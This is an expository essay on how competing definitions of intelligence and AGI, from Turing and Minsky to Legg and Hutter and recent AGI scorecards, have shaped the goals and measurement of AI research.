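# How definitions of artificial intelligence and machine intelligence have framed the goals of the field

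## What a definition of intelligence settles for a research field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build intelligent machines. The name dates from the 1950s, and researchers have since proposed hundreds of definitions of intelligence without agreeing on one. Some consider a machine intelligent to the extent that it thinks or behaves as people do. Others define intelligence as rational action, which means doing whatever best serves a goal, given what one knows. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter presented a formula that scores a machine by the reward it would earn across all computable environments. In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

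People who hold different definitions of intelligence disagree about particular machines. A computer that beats the world chess champion but can do nothing else is a triumph by one standard and close to worthless by another. People with different definitions also tend to build different things. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang starts from the point that a definition influences the path of research.

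### Definition, test and goal

Arguments about what AI is often conflate a definition of intelligence, a test for it and a research goal. A definition states what intelligence is. A test is a procedure for finding out whether a system is intelligent, or how intelligent it is. A goal is a decision about what to build.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use random numbers to show why a test cannot replace a definition. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes is random as far as those tests can detect. If "random" were redefined to mean "passes these tests", a sequence produced by a fixed rule and tuned to pass them would count as random. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in the same way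 in 1923, when he wrote that it "is what is measured by intelligence tests". Taken literally, his definition counts any machine that has memorised the answers as intelligent.

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Wang points out that Turing offered the game only as a sufficient sign of thinking, and acknowledged that a machine might think yet be unable to pass. Much of the public nevertheless mistakes the game for the definition of AI.

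In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian described how a definition can become a research goal. Once researchers have defined some property P, they can try to design a system that provably has P, and then see whether the machine shows P when it runs. Russell and Subramanian concluded that "the choice of what P to study determines the nature of the field", but added that P should be something people actually care about.

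A definition of intelligence gives a field a goal only when somebody adds that more intelligence would be a good thing to have. A microbiologist can define virulence exactly without wanting more of it, and "intelligence is P" does not by itself imply that anyone should build machines with more P. In AI the addition usually goes unspoken, perhaps because the property is in the field's name. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objected to a similar leap by Wang, who had set out to mark off AI as a research area but, in Rapaport's view, had defined only intelligence.

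Small changes in a definition can change what researchers work on. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same journal, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, and notes that this would bring the associated research closer to deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by reward. Commercial definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, differ in a similar way. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind refers to matching them at "most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that such wording shapes what outsiders measure and what the company prioritizes. They base this on the companies' documents and have not measured the effect,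 but OpenAI's wording does call for data on jobs, while Google DeepMind's calls for cognitive tests.

A machine can also count as intelligent under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, against several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic ones without figures on how many workers AI had replaced. A single author did all the scoring, so the details are open to challenge, but it is hard to dispute that these definitions measure different quantities and that better data on one will not settle the others.

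Most researchers never state a definition of intelligence. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find that researchers' assumptions about intelligence show in their methods. A researcher who thinks of intelligence as a single capacity will average scores from many domains into one number, while one who thinks of it as many unrelated capacities will report each domain separately and may regard the average as meaningless.

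A definition of intelligence influences a field's goals but doesn't fully determine them, because the field's experience also shapes the definition. According to Wang, the early field aimed at machines comparable with the human mind, but after several ambitious programmes missed their declared targets, the mainstream retreated to practical problems and single abilities. In that case, failure changed the goal first, and the working idea of intelligence changed afterwards. Wang also concedes that physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, without starting from a definition. A definition settles what would count as success, but money, available techniques and past disappointments also strongly influence what people try.

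### What makes a working definition good

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition summarises how people already use a word; for AI, that is roughly whatever AI researchers have been doing. A working definition proposes how to use the word from now on, and it is the kind that can guide a project. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet". Astronomers had found new objects that made the old usage awkward, so they adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. They chose it because it was a more useful concept, not because they had discovered that Pluto was never a planet.

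Wang judges such proposals by four criteria adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who developed them in 1950 while trying to work out what "probability" should mean.

A definition of intelligence should be similar to common usage. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the deliberately bad example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is easy to measure but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The similarity need not be perfect. Zoologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, even though everyday speech had done so. For Wang, a definition is no longer about intelligence if it fails to cover an ordinary human being, or if it rules out animals, machines or extraterrestrials simply for not being human.

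A definition of intelligence should draw a sharp boundary. Defining it through "mind", "thinking" or "understanding" leaves those words to be defined instead. Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" doesn't specify which problems are hard. If they are the ones only people can solve, a problem stops being hard as soon as a program solves it, and the field can never succeed by its own standard. Even words that seem exact can fail when used to compare people and machines. Chen gives the example of "memory", which an engineer can add to a computer but a teacher cannot add to a pupil.

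A working definition of intelligence should lead to fruitful research. For Wang, this requirement distinguishes it from a dictionary definition, because it should help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

These criteria conflict. A more precise definition is usually less similar to ordinary speech, and the simplest definition may give a designer little help. Wang accepts that each researcher weights the criteria subjectively. Researchers can therefore use them to show that one definition is worse than another in a particular respect, but not to identify a best definition that everyone must accept.

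### Thinking or acting, like humans or rationally

The best-known classification of definitions of artificial intelligence is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It sorts them by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against human beings or against an ideal standard of rationality. Each of the four resulting combinations has had its own research programme.

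How a machine should multiply two seven-digit numbers depends on the aim. If the aim is to act like a human, it should pause for a while and perhaps get a digit wrong, since an instant correct answer would reveal that it is a machine. If the aim is to think like a human, its internal steps should match those of a person with pencil and paper. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took this approach with their General Problem Solver, comparing the order and timing of the program's steps with those of human subjects. If the aim is to think rationally, each step must follow validly from the rules of arithmetic, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. If the aim is to act rationally, the method depends on what the answer is for, so when time is short and a rough estimate is enough, the machine should estimate rather than compute the exact product.

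Rational action need not involve reasoning. A person who pulls away from a hot stove does the right thing faster than deliberation would allow. Russell and Norvig favour this fourth approach and report that it has prevailed through most of the field's history. Its standard, unlike human behaviour, has a general mathematical form, so researchers can sometimes derive designs that provably meet it.

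Wang, who sorts the field into five approaches, thinks it is a mistake to treat the four as different ways to reach the same goal, and compares the goal of flying with the goal of flying as a bird does. Both are legitimate engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will reject good aircraft for not being enough like birds.

Defining intelligence as rational action is also incomplete. In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call the right action the one that makes the agent most successful, and immediately add that this leaves open how and when to evaluate success. Researchers need a more exact vocabulary to specify that.

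### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter introduce that vocabulary with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The game then repeats.

The player is the agent, a term for anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions and produces its observations, which here means the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. In each round, the agent sends an action, its guess, and the environment returns a reward and an observation of how the coins landed. The reward is a number that indicates how well things are going by some chosen standard, here 1 for a dollar and 0 for nothing. The agent's policy, which Legg and Hutter write as π, is the rule it uses to choose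 its next action from what it has observed so far. Examples are "always guess one" and "guess whichever number has come up most often".

Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways: two heads, two tails, or one of each in either order. Guessing one head therefore wins half the time, and any other guess wins a quarter of the time at most. The expected utility of a guess is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a correct guess wins a dollar, the expected utility is 50 cents for "one" and 25 cents for "none" or "two". A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows, so it guesses one. It will still lose half its rounds on average, but the guess is rational because rationality in this sense depends on the quality of the choice, not on how the coins land.

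Suppose instead that each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Two heads come up 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), one head 32% and none 4%. A player who keeps guessing one earns 32 cents a round on average, while guessing two would earn 64. Two becomes the better guess once the chance of heads passes two thirds.

A player who does not know the bias can learn it by counting heads. After 50 rounds with these coins, about 80 of the 100 tosses will have come up heads, and the player can switch to guessing two. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to obtain more reward over time. The coin game is an easy case because the player sees the coins after every guess and learns as much from a loss as from a win. A player who saw only the payout would have to try unpromising guesses to learn their payouts.

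Whether exploration of that kind makes an agent better depends on how much later reward counts, as Legg and Hutter illustrate with two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The second explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up after about 640 rounds and then stays ahead.

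The usual method is discounting. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is, so the total becomes γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward in the first round. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this rate effectively plans about 20 rounds ahead. The quick agent easily outscores the explorer at this rate, but the explorer scores higher at γ = 0.999, so the choice of γ can reverse the ranking without any change in either agent.

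### Four questions for every definition

The coin game is simple enough to show where definitions of intelligence part company. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who supplies the goal? In the game it is whoever decided that a correct guess pays a dollar. Legg and Hutter have the goal reach the agent from outside, through the reward, so that the same agent can face many different goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain, which leaves the goal to the person.

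2. Over which situations does success count? With fair coins, no policy beats "always guess one". Over coins of every possible bias, the player who counts heads does better. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess: if the rules changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

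3. Do time and computing cost count? A player who finds the perfect guess an hour after the coins have settled wins nothing. Russell and Subramanian build such limits into their standard, which they call bounded optimality: running the program that does best among all programs a given machine can run. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. A rat with human-level abilities, they argue, would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

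4. Do the inner workings matter? Two players guess "two" in every round with the biased coins, one after counting heads and the other because two is a lucky number. Their winnings are identical. Russell and Subramanian look first at what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all", and Legg and Hutter also judge by performance alone. The engineer Ricardo Gudwin wanted to examine a system's architecture as well. In the coin game, somebody who judges by performance can still tell the two players apart, but only by changing the coins.

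## Definitions that compare machines with humans

The earliest definitions of machine intelligence took people as the standard, and the best-known definitions of AGI still do. They differ in what a machine has to match, which might be a person's conversation, the work people are paid to do, or a person's scores on psychological tests. A researcher would build and measure different things in each case.

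### Turing, Dartmouth and Minsky

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss, with the imitation game. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

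Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Later writers have often treated those figures as the pass mark. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) identify Turing's criterion as the comparison with the man-woman game and treat the five minutes and the 70% as part of his forecast only.

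Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined witness takes about 30 seconds to answer the sum and is wrong by 100. A researcher who wanted to win the game would therefore need a machine that had very broad abilities and could hide any that people lack. Turing suggested starting with a program that resembled a child's mind and educating it.

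In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College and coined the name "artificial intelligence" for it. They described the problem as making a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This standard is still human, but unlike Turing's game it involves no interrogator or deception. They also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. A researcher who accepted this could work on one feature at a time, such as using language or forming concepts, and count each as progress, even though a machine with only one such ability would lose Turing's game within minutes.

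In *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of early AI programs, Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines "do things that would require intelligence if done by men". The definition fits two of the book's programs well, one that solved algebra problems stated in English and another that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. But a task that requires intelligence from a person, with a person's memory and speed, may not require it from a machine that does the task another way. People need intelligence to multiply large numbers, for example, yet few would call a pocket calculator intelligent.

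Minsky's wording also leaves out what people do without apparent thought, such as recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room. Programmers found these abilities much harder to reproduce than chess, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Researchers who chose tasks by how mentally demanding people find them were therefore likely to start with tasks that suited computers.

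### Passing without understanding

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without being intelligent. For a test lasting an hour, programmers would write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in that time. Each time the interrogator typed a line, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far and send the next line. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block attributed all the intelligence it displayed to them and compared the machine's own intelligence to a toaster's.

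Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had only ten sensible things to say at each of 80 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁸⁰ conversations, about one for every atom in the observable universe. But Block's argument only required the machine to be conceivable. He wanted to show that two systems could behave identically and yet differ in intelligence, because what people mean by "intelligence" includes how a system arrives at its answers.

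In his Chinese room thought experiment, published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching and copying the symbols, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

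Legg and Hutter reply to such arguments that only performance matters. If understanding helps an agent do better, a measure of performance will reflect that. If it changes nothing the agent does, they see no reason to include it in a definition of intelligence. This is a strong reply to Searle if the goal is a machine that can translate Chinese, because he grants that the room performs perfectly, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the machine has a mind.

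Legg and Hutter's reply answers Block less completely. His look-up machine fails once the conversation runs past an hour, so someone who judges intelligence by performance can object that an hour was too small a sample. But Block could enlarge the table to cover every situation in a longer test, and Legg and Hutter would then have to accept the machine as intelligent. The remaining disagreement has little practical importance, since no real computer can hold such a table. A smaller version of the problem does arise in practice, when a model's training data includes the questions of a test and the model has memorised the answers.

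### A test of being human

Block and Searle thought a machine could pass the Turing test too easily, but the cognitive scientist Robert French thought the test would exclude intelligent machines for the wrong reasons. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers decide that a machine can fly if observers watching a radar screen cannot tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes this test can certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and sparrows all fail it.

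French also explained how an interrogator could identify an intelligent machine that had not lived a human life. The interrogator would first ask ordinary people to rate, say, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, and then ask both witnesses the same question. People's answers come from years of half-conscious associations with words and products. A machine without those associations would give unusual ratings, however well it reasoned. French concluded that the game can detect only human intelligence, or something very close to it.

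In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers should stop treating the Turing test as their goal, because it led them to pursue artificial humans who could replace people instead of machines that could extend people's abilities. The test does penalise some useful abilities, such as instant arithmetic.

### Models that passed

Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, have passed the test in its usual modern form. Jones and Bergen reported this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), after circulating their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, each of whom played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine,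 and had to pick the person after at most five minutes. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time.

Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models were told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they were given only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, their rates fell to 36% and 38%. To check that interrogators were not just guessing, Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators picked as the human 23% of the time.

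Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of exactly 15 minutes each. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. An earlier and stricter experiment, Temtsin's *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), set no time limit and also ran the man-woman game as a benchmark. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Temtsin suspects that language models passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. The 15-minute games are evidence against that explanation, though they do not rule it out for much longer conversations. The choice of model and its instructions may matter more, since Jones and Bergen's models did far worse without the persona.

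The result showed little about intelligence, partly because interrogators rarely tested for it. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style to explain their verdicts. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness did not know something, because gaps in knowledge had become a sign that a witness was human. Questions about human experience, which French had expected to expose a machine, were among the least useful, perhaps because the models had been trained on so much text about it.

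The pass rates also do not track ability. GPT-5 is far better than LLaMa-3.1 at mathematics and programming, yet their scores in the longer games differ by less than four percentage points. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators took for a person because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people it played against. Because no machine can be more human than a human, Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of people and machines. Bergen says in UC San Diego's public account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

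A model's ability to pass as human is still worth measuring for anyone who worries about fraud, because a high score shows that the model can deceive strangers. Researchers have also made the imitation game harder. In Wellyanto and colleagues' version, the interrogator chats with a friend and with a person or machine impersonating that friend. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators chose the system over human friends impersonating the author, but in 13 of 20 they chose the real author over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. A system could get better at this test without getting any better at solving problems.

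### Three definitions of AGI

Companies that aim at AGI mostly compare machines with people by what they can do, not by whether the machines can pass for people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, so a system that only handles text might fall short however well it reasons. The phrase excludes raising one's own children, which is unpaid. This definition gives a company reason to automate jobs, starting with the most valuable ones.

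"Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the number of jobs or the total wages. Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact definition that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed for what he calls transformative AI. An AI agent passes his "economic Turing test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. Transformative AI arrives once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. But when machines do a job cheaply, its price falls, so the most thoroughly automated work would count for less and less unless the definition used weights from a fixed date.

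Small differences in wording can move the expected date of AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which adopts a definition similar to OpenAI's, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job, and it is hard to see how a real difference between the two milestones could account for 69 years. The forecasts are old, but the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any predicted date for "AGI".

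*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates a system by its generality (narrow or general) and its performance relative to people. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches the median among adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while the language models of 2023 were general but only emerging. As Aguilera Briones notes, the level that best matches what most people had previously meant by AGI is "competent", which no public general system had reached. The grid lets researchers describe progress in generality and performance separately, without having to name a single day on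 which AGI arrives.

A general system that met the "Competent" standard would surpass every individual in breadth, because no one person is as good as the median lawyer at law, the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower standard. It defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and explicitly does not require the combined expertise of all such adults. It also leaves out physical skills and economic value.

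To make this measurable, they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the tests for machines. A score of 100% means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

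| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

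The most informative result is that both models scored zero for storing memories. A person who reads a story or learns a colleague's preferences will usually remember some of it the next day, and the tests check whether a model can do the same. A developer who wanted to raise GPT-5's score would therefore work on memory before mathematics, where the model already had full marks. Both models are now old, and their successors would presumably score higher.

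Equal weights make the total hard to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would still get nine points from the pair, though it is doubtful that something unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero. A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% on either average, so the choice of average affects the measured distance to AGI but not what counts as reaching it.

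A more basic problem is which human to use for comparison. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to include or what resources each side may use. An accountant with a spreadsheet sets a much higher standard for arithmetic than one with a pencil. Hendrycks and colleagues address part of this problem by naming their tasks and specifying a well-educated adult, but they still have to justify choosing that adult over a farmer who cannot read but can judge soil by touch. They could justify this only by saying that they are measuring the abilities valued in schooling and office work.

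### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's definition of AGI had financial consequences because of the company's partnership with Microsoft, a major investor. Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable models. This gave OpenAI a possible reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

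Fletcher and Khan report that leaked documents later revealed that OpenAI's technology would have to generate $100 billion in profits before the company could declare AGI. Profit is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it is a poor sign of intelligence. A company could reach the total by selling advertisements alongside an unchanged model, but not by giving away a far more capable one. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a model can do.

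In his lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Elon Musk alleged that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's licence might not have covered the model. GPT-4 also counted as "emerging" on Google DeepMind's grid and scored 27% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. People could agree on what GPT-4 could do and still reach these different verdicts, depending on how they defined AGI.

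In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would also depend on the panel's decision. The companies amended the agreement again in 2026. According to the news digest Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive and runs through 2032, so the companies do not need to define intelligence to know when it ends.

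### Right once and right every time

All these definitions involve being able to do a task, which could mean doing it once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. The test has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill.

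The researchers put each question to each model six times. They then calculated the chance that a single answer would be right and the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

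Part of this drop is expected, because a model with 97.8% accuracy on single answers would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time if its errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy but got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time, because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, though, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly. The other half came from questions it answered correctly some of the time. The difference would matter to an employer, because staff can learn to avoid a consistent weakness but have to check everything if the errors are unpredictable.

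On single answers, the best models did better than people. Four people attempted each original question once, without a calculator or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test. That figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. The selection also worked against the models, since every original question had been answered wrongly by at least one model in an earlier group. Nobody asked the people to answer repeatedly or to try the variants, so the study shows that models fall short of perfect consistency but not whether people do better.

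People and models also found different questions hard. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worst on the types where people did best, with a correlation of −0.64. People had most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models sometimes failed, which may exaggerate the pattern. The pattern is still a problem for any test that borrows its structure from human psychology. A person who can solve hard logic puzzles can nearly always count objects, so an examiner need not check, but a machine has to be tested on both.

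### Whether people are the right yardstick

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject human ability as a model of general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range for generality because they cannot see what lies outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history but who is weak compared with a modern chess program. Such a program is not especially hard to write. People are also poor at navigating by echo, as bats do.

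Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They argue that a human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without those limits. But the fraction of all possible problems that people can handle is a strange measure of usefulness, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn and nobody wants them solved.

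Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new skill, an approach they share with Chollet. A researcher with this goal would try to shorten learning times instead of collecting tests of fixed abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a machine with limited resources does better by concentrating them. They therefore argue that different systems should fold proteins and laundry.

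Their definition still measures machines against people, since half of it requires outperforming people at what people do. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and they leave that open. The prediction about specialists is also hard to test, because when a broad model does well, they attribute this to specialisation inside it, such as separate groups of parameters for different kinds of input. That may be correct, but then a company could follow their advice by building the kind of general-purpose model they argue against.

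In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal rather than propose a better definition of it. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, makes a choice about values look technical, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for by assuming that a general one will serve every purpose. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead, and more communities to help choose them. The Microsoft contract supports their point about consensus, since two companies worked together for years under a term whose meaning they later had to renegotiate.

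The main argument for using humans as the reference point is that they are the only known example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues add that psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests for people, so researchers need not invent their own measure. In their results, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which a company that tested its models only on mathematics and programming could easily have missed. Comparison with people is also unavoidable when the question is about people, such as whether an employer could use AI to replace its staff or a fraudster could use it to impersonate a relative.

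Humans show that general intelligence is possible, but a single example does not show which of their features another kind of system would need. Comparing machines with humans is most useful for checking a system's breadth, with the tasks, the people and their tools all specified in advance. It is much less useful for deciding what to build. A hospital that wants a program to read chest scans can compare it with radiologists, but should want it to keep improving after it surpasses them.

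## Intelligence as rational action on a real machine

A hospital that wants its scan-reading program to keep improving after it surpasses the radiologists needs a standard that does not depend on radiologists' performance. The obvious one is how well the program achieves a goal, such as finding tumours without sending healthy patients for surgery. Researchers moved towards standards of this kind over several decades. They began with goals that an action either achieves or doesn't, and later weighed outcomes by value and probability. They then had to decide what to expect of a machine with limited time to choose an action.

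### From imitating people to achieving goals

John McCarthy co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, which took as its standard behaviour that people would call intelligent in a human. He later disliked the suggestion that AI imitates anything. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), when his interviewer, Nils Nilsson, mentions using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy objects to calling it imitation. He relates intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the one doing them is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

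In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for lay readers, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as physical strength and money. The definition does not mention humans, and McCarthy thought many animals and some machines had intelligence of various kinds and degrees. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later adopted the definition.

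When asked in the same article for a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to humans, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. He still took the ultimate aim of AI to be programs that achieve goals as well as people do, but he no longer required those programs to work the way people do.

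In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 lecture draft, McCarthy described three ways to pursue AI. Researchers could imitate the nervous system, study human psychology, or study the everyday world in which people achieve goals, then write programs to cope with it. He preferred the last and thought it had succeeded most. Today's leading systems are instead neural networks, which descend from attempts to imitate the nervous system. But their developers still mostly apply McCarthy's standard, judging them by what they achieve rather than by their resemblance to a brain.

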